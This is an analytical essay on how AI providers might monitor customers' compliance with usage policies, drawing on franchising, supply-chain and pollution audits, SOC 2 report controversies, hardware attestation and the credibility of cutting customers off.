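A franchisor such as Burger King lets independent businesses, its franchisees, trade under its name and use its methods for a fee. Software vendors mostly audit to count copies, but franchisors check how people work, for example whether a kitchen is clean or a store opens on time. An AI provider would similarly have to check how customers use its model. The record of franchising suggests that supervision works only on what someone checks. Franchisors have looked closely at what affects sales and much less closely at how franchisees treat their workers.

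Franchisors need to supervise because their outlets share a name. Klein (1995), in *The economics of franchise contracts*, explains that a franchisee that lowers its quality keeps the savings, while the whole chain loses customers. The temptation to cut quality is strongest where customers seldom return. Ji and Weil (2009), in *Does Ownership Structure Influence Regulatory Behavior?*, describe a fast-food outlet beside an interstate highway, whose owner might hire poor-quality staff because most customers are passing through.

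The chat firm similarly keeps everything it saves by closing its review desk at night. If a user then comes to harm, some of the damage may fall on the provider and on other services that use the same model.

### The tools of supervision

7-Eleven's Australian franchise contracts are unusually well documented because the Fair Work Ombudsman, a government agency that enforces employment law, examined them. The network had 626 stores and about 442 franchise operators at the end of 2015, according to the agency's inquiry report (Fair Work Ombudsman, 2016). The table compares 7-Eleven's tools for supervising franchisees with the nearest equivalents for AI.

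| Tool | 7-Eleven in Australia | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | A manual that the contract obliged franchisees to follow | Usage policy |
| Field staff | District managers visited every fortnight | None in the standard contracts |
| Inspections | Trained head-office staff reviewed each store twice a year | Audit right |
| Shared systems | Most stores ran their payroll through 7-Eleven's service, which later became compulsory | The provider's API |
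| Financial data | 7-Eleven could see each store's profit and loss statements | The provider's count of usage |
| Charge for a breach | 7-Eleven could bill the franchisee for investigating it | Microsoft's rule on audit costs |
| Taking over | 7-Eleven could enter and run a store that failed to stay open | None |
| Ending the contract | Termination for a material breach, usually after a chance to fix it | Suspension and termination |

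Other franchisors also send mystery shoppers, who pose as customers and report on the service, or make franchisees buy from approved suppliers.

Buying supplies from the franchisor also makes it harder for a franchisee to under-report its sales. Franchisors usually charge a percentage of sales, and Ji and Weil point out that a franchisor that sells ingredients to an outlet can use those purchases to estimate the outlet's sales. Profits would be harder to check, because a franchisee can manipulate its figures for labour costs. Similarly, an AI provider knows how much text the chat firm's app processes, but not how much the firm spends on its reviewers.

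### Company-owned and franchised restaurants

Many chains own some of their outlets and franchise the rest, so researchers can compare the two under the same brand. In *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, Jin and Leslie used 127,111 county inspections of 24,304 restaurants in Los Angeles between July 1995 and December 1998. Inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100. Customers rarely saw the results until January 1998, when the county, following a television exposé, began issuing cards graded A, B or C for restaurants to display in their windows.

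Before the grade cards were introduced, company-owned outlets scored about one point higher on average than franchised ones, and 4.9 points higher at Burger King. Once customers could see the grades, the average gap became negligible and Burger King's fell to 0.1. Jin and Leslie conclude that franchisees had been relying on the chain's reputation to bring in customers while doing less to protect it.

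The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. The gap remained when Jin and Leslie compared restaurants in the same area, but in one of their most demanding tests it was no longer statistically significant. The few restaurants that changed hands are another reason for doubt. Twenty outlets went from company ownership to a franchisee before the cards arrived, and their average score rose from 78.9 to 83.2, when it should have fallen. The new owners may have made improvements when they took over.

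The cards had a much larger effect than ownership did. The average score for all restaurants rose from about 77 to 90, although part of that increase came from a 1997 change in the scoring rules. Jin and Leslie's earlier work linked the cards to a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. Inspections changed behaviour far more once customers could act on the results. The county had inspected these restaurants before the cards, but its inspectors could not fine anybody and closed a restaurant only in extreme cases.

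Ji and Weil made a similar comparison for wages, using 1,768 US Labor Department investigations from 2001 to 2005 at outlets of the twenty largest fast-food brands. Investigators found that outlets owed their workers $1,350 on average. Franchised outlets owed about $1,000 more than company-owned ones, and $4,265 more after Ji and Weil adjusted for differences such as brand, location and size.

The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the statistical model. Only about 5% of the investigated outlets, roughly 90 restaurants, were company-owned, and the department chose where to investigate, so the sample may not be typical. But the direction of the result is believable, because the franchisors' contracts made franchisees responsible for obeying employment law, and the franchisors did not explicitly monitor whether they did. The government did little monitoring either, investigating fewer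 than 1% of these outlets a year.

An owner's concern for reputation may not be enough to close such gaps. Researchers who examined health-code violations at 1,492 quick-service restaurants in the southeastern United States report in Food Manufacturing's *Who Owns That Restaurant?* that family-owned franchises had more violations than the others. They had expected these franchises to do best because they thought families would protect their good name.

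### Making the franchise worth keeping

A franchisor can write some requirements into the contract, such as a minimum number of staff, and ask a court to enforce them. Klein argues that this is rarely enough, because nobody can fully specify good work in advance and franchisees will aim for whatever the contract measures. Franchisors therefore rely on what Klein calls self-enforcement. They let franchisees earn more than they could elsewhere, monitor them, and end the contracts of those who perform badly.

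Klein expresses this as a simple condition. Let W₁ be what a franchisee can gain by cheating before the franchisor catches it and ends the contract. Let W₂ be the present value of the extra profit that it would earn in future by staying honest. The franchisee will perform if

W₂ ≥ W₁

Suppose closing the night desk saves the chat firm $200,000 a year and the provider would take two years to notice. Ignoring interest, the firm would gain $400,000 by cheating, so it will stay honest only if continued access to the model is worth at least $400,000 more than its next best option. If audits cut the delay to six months, that advantage need only be $100,000. A provider can therefore make up for weak monitoring by offering a more valuable relationship, or monitor more closely if the relationship is worth less.

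The economist Lester Telser objected that this arrangement would break down as in the inspection game, because a franchisor whose franchisees never cheat would stop monitoring them. Klein replies that franchisees can see how much monitoring there is before they decide whether to cheat. That is true when a district manager visits every fortnight, but it would not be true of an AI provider's customers if they never heard about audits of other customers.

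The best evidence that franchisors leave extra profit with franchisees comes from McDonald's. Kaufmann and Lafontaine (1994), in *The Costs of Control*, used financial data to estimate that a new McDonald's franchise was worth $300,000 to $455,000 more than the franchisee paid for it, in 1982 dollars ($460,000 to $700,000 in 1994 dollars). McDonald's could apparently have charged far more than the $45,000 initial fee that Klein reports.

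Researchers dispute why McDonald's did not charge franchisees a large fee. Kaufmann and Lafontaine argue that the people it wanted as franchisees could not raise the money. Klein calls this explanation "incredible", because people who buy outlets from retiring franchisees can finance the purchase. He argues that a court might order McDonald's to refund a large fee when it ended a contract, and that a franchisee that expected a refund would have little to fear from termination.

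McDonald's was also the only brand in Ji and Weil's study whose franchised outlets did not owe more back wages per underpaid employee than its company-owned ones. This is consistent with its franchisees having more to lose, but one brand is weak evidence.

Klein also explains that only future profits give a franchisee a reason to behave. A large payment at the start of the relationship does not, because the money is gone whether or not the franchisee cheats. Overlooking this is a common mistake, which Klein had made in an earlier paper. Coors, for example, gave its beer distributors valuable exclusive territories without charging an initial fee. The distributors had to buy refrigerated trucks and warehouses, but they could have used or sold these elsewhere. If they cheated, they stood to lose the unusually good return that came with the territory. By the same reasoning, the chat firm has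 a reason to keep its promise because connecting its app to another model would cost money, not because it has already spent money connecting to this one.

The law can weaken the threat of termination. Some US states allow a franchisor to end a contract only for "good cause", and some require it to give the franchisee notice and a chance to fix the problem. Klein argues that such laws let a franchisee cheat for longer, so the franchisor has to leave the franchisee more profit to keep it honest. Klein cites a 1991 study by Brickley, Dark and Weisbach, which found less franchising in states with good-cause laws. This fits the argument, although those states may differ in other ways. The laws also protect franchisees from a franchisor that wants to take over a profitable outlet, a benefit that Klein's condition leaves out.

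### 7-Eleven Australia

7-Eleven supervised its Australian stores closely, but many underpaid their workers for years. Most of the workers the Fair Work Ombudsman surveyed were international students.

7-Eleven's payroll service would not accept an hourly rate below the legal minimum, so franchisees falsified the hours. In one of the inquiry's examples, an employee worked 20 hours at A$15 an hour and earned A$300. The legal rate was A$23.15, so the store entered 12.96 hours at that rate, which also came to A$300. The payroll record showed a lawful wage and matched the amount the employee received.

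The twice-yearly reviews concentrated on how the stores looked. They also checked that each store had posted a roster and completed its timesheets, but until July 2015 they apparently did not compare the timesheets with the wages. Employees and franchisees said that, to pass the reviews, some stores put up a false roster in the weeks when they expected a visit and others had staff sign blank timesheets, sometimes in bulk.

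Comparing timesheets with wages would have caught only the careless stores, because some owners altered the timesheets to match the payroll. In 2009 and 2010 the regulator audited 56 of 7-Eleven's franchisees in and around Melbourne by collecting their records, and 39 appeared compliant. It later acknowledged that this method would not have detected carefully falsified records and may have understated the problem.

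Its next check was unannounced. On a Saturday evening in September 2014, inspectors arrived at 20 stores in three cities at the same time. They interviewed the staff on duty, photographed rosters and timesheets, and demanded pay records and security footage. They found significant underpayment at seven stores and other breaches at nine. They could not prove a breach at the remaining four, but only one of the 20 stores produced records that fully matched what the inspectors had seen that night.

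At one store, an inspector photographed a timesheet that showed an employee working 56 hours that week, but the timesheet the owner later handed over showed 23. At another, the payroll for one week listed 103.74 hours of work, although a store that never closes needs at least 168. Twelve of the 20 stores had too few people on the payroll to stay open around the clock. Only one store had its franchisee behind the counter on the night of the visits, which makes it less likely that the owners were working the missing hours themselves.

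The best evidence often came from records that stores kept for other purposes. Employees signed a log when they measured the fuel in the tanks each night and when they checked fridge temperatures. In one case, the fuel log placed a worker in the store at times when the owner's records listed him as absent. 7-Eleven gave the inspectors that store's fuel records, along with payroll and till reports, so it could have made some of the same comparisons itself.

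7-Eleven also had earlier warnings. It knew about the regulator's audits in 2009 and about a court case, begun in 2010, against a franchisee that had recorded only half of the hours its employees worked. Employees who complained to 7-Eleven said it usually told them to talk to the franchisee or the regulator. 7-Eleven said it would approach a franchisee only if the employee agreed to be named, and many refused.

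7-Eleven may have failed to act partly because it gained from stores that looked profitable. It took 57% of each store's gross profit, which is calculated before wages. One store reported a net profit of about A$34,000 in a year when it underpaid its staff by about A$75,000. If it had paid them properly, it would have lost around A$40,000. The owner later sold the store for close to the original purchase price, and 7-Eleven collected a fee of about A$100,000 on the sale.

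The franchisees seem to have had plenty to lose, since stores sold for between A$500,000 and A$1.5 million. But in Klein's terms, the threat of termination failed because cheating could go unnoticed for years. Even when it found cheating, the franchisor thought it could do little. Its chairman told a Senate committee that a franchisee that repaid its staff had cured the breach, so 7-Eleven could not end the contract. The competition regulator agreed that this was generally so, but noted that a franchisor could end a contract for fraud without notice if the contract allowed it. A cure period that lets a business repay what it took, with no further penalty, gives it little reason to be honest.

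After a television investigation in August 2015, some 7-Eleven franchise owners began paying the full legal wage through the payroll system and making employees hand part of it back in cash. The company investigated and ended four franchise agreements between September 2015 and March 2016.

In December 2016, 7-Eleven signed a three-year agreement with the regulator, the Fair Work Ombudsman. According to the Ombudsman's *7-Eleven compliance partnership report*, employees now clock in with a thumbprint, and cameras at the tills photograph them during their shifts. In one store, the photographs showed that a man had worked 66 minutes beyond his paid shift. He had not clocked off, and the franchisee had entered his scheduled finishing time by hand.

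The accounting firm PwC also recalculated the pay of about 200 employees in each of three annual audits. In the first audit, it found that 7-Eleven had missed a change in the legal rates, probably by accident, and had underpaid 1,896 people by a total of A$102,167. The finding was useful, but recalculating wages would not by itself reveal cash that employees had handed back.

By February 2020, 7-Eleven had repaid more than A$173 million to current and former employees of its franchisees. The regulator's own inquiry had recovered about A$293,500 by April 2016. The difference shows how little of the underpayment a store-by-store investigation could recover, even with skilled inspectors who had legal powers.

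### Control and liability

Under Australian law at the time of the inquiry, the franchisee was the employer and 7-Eleven had no direct responsibility for the wages. In 2016 the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth advised franchisors to look at their franchisees' workplace arrangements, because politicians were proposing stricter rules in that year's election. Parliament passed such rules in 2017. A franchisor with significant influence or control over a franchisee's affairs can now be liable for underpayment that it knew or could reasonably be expected to have known about. It has a defence if it took reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

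US law can discourage franchisors from controlling how franchisees manage their staff. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), a teenage employee of a Domino's franchisee sued the franchisor over alleged sexual harassment by a supervisor. The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for Domino's. The majority held that setting detailed standards for running a store did not make Domino's responsible for how the franchisee's staff treated each other. Domino's would have been responsible only if it had kept or taken over general control of matters such as hiring, discipline and everyday conduct at work.

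This ruling gives franchisors a reason to inspect the pizzas and to avoid supervising the staff. Elmore and Griffith object in *Franchisor Power as Employment Control* that franchisees often cannot pay what they owe, so enforcing employment law may depend on holding the franchisor responsible.

An AI provider would face the same choice. To find out whether the chat firm reviews its crisis messages, the provider would have to look at staff rotas, training and supervision, and might then tell the firm to hire more people. If a court treated that as control, the provider could be more exposed to lawsuits than if it had never checked. A rule like Australia's would make checking safer for the provider, because its audits would be evidence that it had taken reasonable steps. But the Australian rule applies only to franchisors that already have significant influence, so a provider that stayed out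 of its customers' operations might escape a similar rule.

### What carries over to AI

An AI provider has less reason to supervise than a franchisor does. A customer who gets food poisoning at one Burger King may avoid them all, but most users of the chat service would not know whose model wrote the replies. The provider's name might come up only if an outsider investigated, as happened to OpenAI when a consumer group tested FoloToy's teddy bear. But the chat firm trades under its own name, so it would bear more of the damage to its reputation than a franchisee would. This gives it a better reason to behave well if its users can tell when something has gone wrong, but a user in crisis has no way of knowing whether a nurse was supposed to read the message.

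The provider also has less to take away than a franchisor does. The chat firm may be able to change models in a week, while a McDonald's franchisee cannot become a Burger King franchisee that quickly. If a rival's model is about as good and costs about the same, W₂ is little more than the cost of switching. A provider could raise W₂ by offering customers with a good compliance record benefits they would lose on leaving, such as lower prices or early access to new models. Franchising suggests that this would do more than a large deposit that the provider had to refund. But it would cost the provider money, and a firm that was good at falsifying its records would also get the benefits.

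Auditors could copy the inspectors' methods more easily. If the chat firm says that a trained reviewer is always on duty, its payroll should show at least 168 hours of review work a week, which an auditor could check in a single document. The auditor could also compare the review log with records that the firm keeps for other reasons, such as phone bills for calls to users or reviewers' computer login times. An unannounced video call to the review desk on a Saturday night would be a cheap version of the 2014 visits. But most audit clauses require notice, so the contract would have to allow unannounced calls.

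A provider could also follow the example of Los Angeles's grade cards by requiring the chat firm to show users its latest inspection result, or by publishing the result itself. Users could then choose a safer service, so a bad result could lose the firm customers even if it could easily switch models. But the Los Angeles inspectors were county officials who visited every restaurant and scored them all by the same rules. People would have less reason to trust grades from a provider that earned money from the businesses it graded.

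A provider might gain most from copying 7-Eleven's shared systems. It could require customers with crisis services to use review software that sends it the time of each review and the reviewer's login, but not the message. It could then compare those records with its own classifier's count of crises every day, instead of waiting for an audit. A customer could still cheat by having somebody click through the messages without reading them, as 7-Eleven's franchisees found a way around the payroll system. But it would have to pay that person to work all night, which would use up much of the money it had hoped to save.

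## Can a customer's own report, or an auditor it pays, be trusted?

Inspecting customers costs money, so a provider might instead ask them to report on their own compliance, or to hire an auditor and send in the result. Other industries have long relied on both, and their experience suggests that auditors who depend on the inspected company for work often miss or hide violations. In one large experiment, though, auditors became far more honest when someone other than the company chose them, paid them and checked their work.

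### Four kinds of evidence

The provider could ask for evidence of the chat firm's crisis reviews in four forms.

| Evidence | Who checks it | What it could establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | Nobody | That an officer of the firm vouched for the reviews | Whether the reviews happened |
| Questionnaire with documents | The provider's staff, from their desks | That the firm has a review log and a rota, and that the two agree | Whether the documents are genuine |
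| Outside auditor's report | An auditor, usually one the firm hires | Whether a sample of logged reviews matches payroll and phone records | How hard the auditor looked |
| Technical attestation | Software | Which crisis filter ran, and on which messages | What staff did with the flagged messages |

A customer's signed statement has some value even if nobody checks it. The officer who has to sign may first ask the staff who would know whether it is true. If it later proves false, the provider has a clearer case for ending the contract, provided that the wording was specific. For example, "A trained employee opened every flagged message within 15 minutes" leaves much less room for an honest misunderstanding than "We comply with the usage policy."

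A questionnaire is only as reliable as the documents that support it, and the firm normally chooses those. The provider could easily make the questionnaire more reliable by choosing them itself. It might ask on a Tuesday for the full review log and payroll records from three nights in March, due Wednesday. A firm with real records could send them in an hour, while a firm without them would have a day to invent consistent records for all three nights. 7-Eleven's franchisees falsified matching records, but they had weeks to do it.

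### Card payments

The card payment industry has long used self-assessment under contract. Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks require banks to make merchants follow a common security standard, PCI DSS, so flow-down clauses bind even small shops. Merchants that handle more than six million of a network's transactions a year generally need a yearly assessment, usually from an outside firm they hire. Most smaller merchants fill in a questionnaire about their own security, and an executive signs it. Many must also let an approved company scan their internet-facing systems every quarter, which tests part of what they claim.

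Large companies have passed outside assessments and still had data stolen. The American retailer Target passed one in September 2013, and by mid-December attackers had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it. Heartland Payment Systems, a payment processor, passed an assessment in 2008, the same year attackers took more than 100 million card numbers from its network.

After the Heartland breach, a senior Visa executive said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. That may well be true, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because investigators who search a breached network nearly always find some lapse. Either the assessor missed the lapse or it arose after the assessment, and the company's customers had only the certificate to go by.

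These breaches show that a certificate is weak evidence about a particular company on a particular day. The assessments may still be useful, since companies that pass may suffer fewer breaches than companies that don't.

The card networks can also catch false reports in a way that an AI provider could not. When criminals use stolen cards, banks can often trace the cards back to one shop where all the victims had paid, so a merchant that lied on its questionnaire runs a real risk of exposure. If the chat firm misses a crisis message, no similar pattern appears in anybody's data, and the person who wrote it may never tell anyone.

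### Factory auditors

Thousands of multinational companies set rules on working conditions in their suppliers' factories and send private auditors to check compliance. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits that one large auditing company carried out at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did.

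The study counts the violations that auditors reported, because nobody knows how many there really were. Suppliers that pay for their own audits might run better factories, so the finding about payment is suggestive but not conclusive.

Auditors also reported fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Short and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a returning auditor tends to look again at the problems found last time and may grow friendly with the managers. An auditor who knew the chat firm well would find its records faster, but might stop asking whether the filter worked well.

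Teams with less experience or training also found less. Managers of auditors told the researchers that experience teaches "tricks of the trade", such as how to detect child labour when no children are present. Nobody has much experience of auditing AI deployments, so early audits would probably miss a lot even if the auditors were honest.

A bad audit can have terrible consequences. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

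Auditors can also miss a problem by coming at the wrong time. Murphy (2024), in *The auditor's role in supply chain due diligence*, describes a New York Times investigation into migrant children who worked illegally for suppliers of well-known American brands. Some auditors had left before the children arrived for the night shift. An auditor who visited the chat firm during office hours would likewise miss what happens at its night desk.

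### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should pay the auditor comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to file a yearly audit. An auditor visits the plant three times, measures the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator.

In this system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) per audit on average, but an honest audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

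Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one, which ran for two years and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
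- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

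Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system, which let the researchers measure how much those auditors had been lying. For particulates, a form of air pollution, the auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. The falsification also showed in the share of readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, which was 73% for the auditors and 19% for the engineers.

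Under the old system, about 56% of readings across all pollutants were actually within the limits, and auditors overstated that share by 29 percentage points. Under the new system they overstated it by about five points, so false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came mainly from the incentives and not from hiring better people.

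Plants in the new system then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the overall difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

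The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters. Accurate reports changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to impose a serious penalty. When its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in more than 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in fewer than 10% of cases.

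The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Pay may have mattered, since reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect what auditors earned. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system soon after a surprise visit to one of their clients, which suggests that rechecks work even without a bonus.

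The new system did not end false reporting, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period. The researchers estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

A provider could look for the same pattern in the chat firm's reports. If the contract allows 15 minutes for each review and most are logged at 13 or 14, somebody probably filled in the times afterwards. Real response times would vary more, with some reviews taking two minutes and a few taking forty, well over the limit.

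### SOC 2 reports

Software companies already buy many audits to reassure their customers, mostly SOC 2 reports on their security controls. These reports can also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether a system processes data correctly, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'Fast and Easy' Threaten SOC Credibility* (2026). The audited company hires the accountant, just as the plants in Gujarat hired their auditors.

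The provider could learn from an honest SOC 2 report that the chat firm controls who can read its users' messages, but normally not whether a nurse reads the urgent ones. To check that, the provider would have to specify its own tests, such as comparing the review log with payroll for 50 randomly chosen nights. American accountants can perform tests that a client specifies and report what they find.

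Dozens of vendors now sell software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 audits, and some also introduce those companies to an auditor. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026) warns accountants that a contract with such a vendor can threaten their independence if it limits their power to set an audit's scope, obtain evidence or report deficiencies. An auditor that gets most of its work through one vendor has a reason to keep that vendor happy, even if no single client matters much to the auditor.

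The most detailed allegations of sham audits concern Delve, a start-up that promised to make companies compliant within days. In *Delve*, deepdelver (2026), writing anonymously as an employee of a Delve customer, accuses the start-up of writing the auditors' conclusions itself before any auditor had seen the evidence. The accusation rests on a leaked set of draft reports, 494 of them for SOC 2. All but one contained the same sentence about security software, and nearly all shared the same grammatical mistakes.

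The test results are harder to explain than the shared wording, which alone would prove little because many companies use the same security measures and templates. The drafts included 259 reports that were supposed to cover several months of operation. In every one, the auditor had been unable to test whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left. Even if each company had a 99% chance of losing no customers in that time, there would be only about a 7% chance that all 259 lost none. All 259 also reported no security incidents, in a sentence missing the same word.

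Delve denied the accusations. It said that no two of its audit reports were the same, and told a customer that the drafts were only a starting point. deepdelver replied that several finished reports matched their drafts except for the auditor's digital signature. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on the dispute. deepdelver is anonymous and has a grievance, so is not an ideal source, but the leaked documents are specific enough for others to check.

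The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it does not name. Delve is also no longer associated with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed it, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*.

If the account is right, the customers had little reason to complain. deepdelver admits that the writer's own company knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies because it had no time to rewrite them. It needed the report to close sales. The price was another warning sign, as it was in Gujarat. Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 while adding a second certification and a 200-hour test by hired hackers. If the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, it would have paid $30 an hour and left nothing for the audits.

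The accounting profession has begun to look for such reports. American accounting firms review one another's work, and Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes new guidance for these reviewers. According to the guidance, one SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal a problem. If an auditor's timelines look unreasonably short, the reviewer might compare about five of its audits for different clients and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

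A provider could easily copy this. A single report on the chat firm might look thorough, but a provider that received reports from 100 customers could run a program to find recurring passages. The provider would have to set aside the standard legal wording and focus on the findings, which ought to differ between businesses.

### What hardware can prove

Technical attestation avoids the problem of an auditor favoring the customer that pays it, because a chip produces the evidence. Suppose the chat firm runs its crisis filter on a rented server, and the provider wants to confirm that the firm is using the version they agreed on. Attestation then takes four steps.

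1. The server's processor loads the filter into a protected part of its memory and computes a hash of it, a short code that would change if anybody altered the program. Engineers call this a measurement.
2. The provider sends the server a random number. The processor signs a statement that contains the measurement and the number, using a secret key that only the chip holds. The random number stops the firm from sending an old statement again.
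3. The provider's own software, called the verifier, checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. It then compares the measurement with that of the agreed filter.
4. Once the verifier is satisfied, the filter signs a receipt for each message it handles, with a hash of the message and the filter's verdict. If an AI model does the work, engineers call this an inference receipt.

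The provider could use these receipts to confirm that the filter had checked a message, without having to keep the message itself. It could also refuse any request to its model that arrived without a receipt, so the firm could not skip the filter when traffic was heavy. The measurement should include the filter's settings as well as its code. Otherwise the firm could make the filter less sensitive without changing the receipts.

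Attestation identifies the program that ran but does not show that it works well. The filter in the earlier example, which flagged 1,000 of 200,000 messages and missed about 400 crises, would still have produced 200,000 valid receipts. Someone still has to test the agreed filter on real messages and retest it when the way users write changes.

The evidence also depends on the chip keeping its key secret, even from the company that houses it. Cloud companies already rent out servers with this kind of protection, but in 2025 academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from modern server processors, in an attack called TEE.fail. Someone with such a key can forge a statement that a program ran when it didn't. The attack requires physical access to the server, so the provider could trust a receipt from a large cloud company's data centre more than one from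 a machine in the chat firm's office.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a stronger design for AI chips. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitor everything that went in or out. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the signing keys and could also disable the chip for good. The processors could combine their records into one general claim about a large system without revealing the details. The design is mainly meant for agreements between states, and early versions may have to compromise on security, according to the paper. A provider with a customer like the chat firm would more likely use what cloud companies already sell.

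None of this shows what happens at the review desk. The firm could run its review software in protected memory too, and give each nurse a physical security key for logging in. The provider would then have good evidence that somebody used a nurse's key at 3:12 a.m. and that a particular message stayed on the screen for 90 seconds. But it would not know whether the nurse read the message, understood it or phoned anyone.

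Receipts could still make a human auditor's work much easier. An auditor who relies on the chat firm's own list of flagged messages has to worry that the firm deleted the ones nobody reviewed. Signed receipts would give the auditor a reliable list, so the auditor could start by asking what happened to each message on it.

### Getting an honest report

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried to get companies to report their own violations by reducing the penalties when they do. If a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and fixes it promptly, the EPA can drop the punitive part of the fine. It can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rule. This is close to what the theory of self-reporting recommends.

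The results of a commitment to self-police depend on the record of the site making it. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) quotes research by Michael Toffel and Jodi Short on the EPA's self-policing programme. On average, industrial sites that committed to police themselves went on to have fewer accidents that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. The evidence for both effects was strong among sites with clean records, but the researchers found no such evidence among sites with worse records.

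Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which companies kept their promises to self-regulate. Companies followed through more often when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when the companies had volunteered without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a history of violations were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

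A provider could apply this by accepting self-reports from customers whose past reports had passed a check, and checking other customers more often. A new customer like the chat firm would have no record, so the provider would need to verify its first few reports before relying on them. Routine checks for all customers, with a cure period for any breach a customer reported itself, would also work better than demanding a report from one firm under threat of suspension.

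For outside audits, the provider could copy the Gujarat design fairly closely. Customers would pay a fixed fee into a pool, each would be assigned an auditor at random, and a second auditor would repeat a fifth of the audits. The second auditor could use the same logs and payroll records as the first, which makes rechecking easier than in Gujarat, where the pollution itself might have changed between visits. But rechecking would expose private messages to more people, so it might have to leave out the transcripts.

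Rechecks are efficient because an auditor has many clients. Suppose one auditor covers ten customers and approves them all without looking. If each audit has a 20% chance of being rechecked, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten will be. Even if a recheck spots a worthless audit only half the time, the auditor has a 65% chance of being caught within the year. The chat firm might accept a 20% risk of a recheck, but an auditor that wanted to stay in business would be unwise to help it.

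Someone other than the provider should probably run the auditor pool, because a provider that assigned the auditors and set their pay might come to prefer the ones who found nothing wrong with its largest customers. Gujarat's regulator didn't have this conflict of interest, since it earned nothing from the plants it regulated.

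## Can a provider credibly threaten to cut a customer off?

Even an honest audit deters nobody unless a bad result has consequences. An AI provider can't bill the chat firm for missed crisis messages, so its main sanction is to stop selling to the firm, and standard terms let it do so quickly. The threat is strongest against a customer that depends on one model and brings the provider little revenue. It is much weaker against a large customer, and in 2026 the US government responded to a provider's conditions with threats of its own.

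### When the threat works

The customer has to believe that the provider will act. Let t be the chance that a provider that has found a breach really does end the customer's access. The condition for deterrence then becomes

p × d × t × L ≥ g

In the earlier example, the provider had to audit 20% of firms a year to keep the review desks open, assuming it cut off every firm it caught. If firms think it would cut off only half of the firms it catches, it has to audit 40%. If they think it would cut off fewer than one in five, no audit rate is high enough.

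The customer's loss, L, depends mostly on how long it takes to find a substitute. Suppose the chat firm loses $100,000 for each week its service is down. The earlier loss of $2 million then amounts to 20 weeks without a model. If the firm could connect to a rival provider's model in one week, for $50,000 in engineering, it would lose only $150,000. Closing the night desk saves $200,000 a year, so the firm would close the desk even if it were certain to be caught.

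A provider that cuts off a customer also loses the profit from that customer. Suppose a small chat firm brings the provider $60,000 a year in profit, a large bank brings it $20 million, and stopping a breach is worth $400,000 in either case. The provider would drop the chat firm and keep the bank, and the bank probably knows this. Seeing the provider drop small firms would not convince the bank that it could be dropped too.

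Cutting off the chat firm would also hurt the people the provider wanted to protect, because users in distress would open the app and get no response. The firm could fairly point this out. The threat of a milder sanction might therefore be more credible. The provider could stop the firm from adding new users until the desk reopened, or withhold its newest model.

### How easily customers can leave

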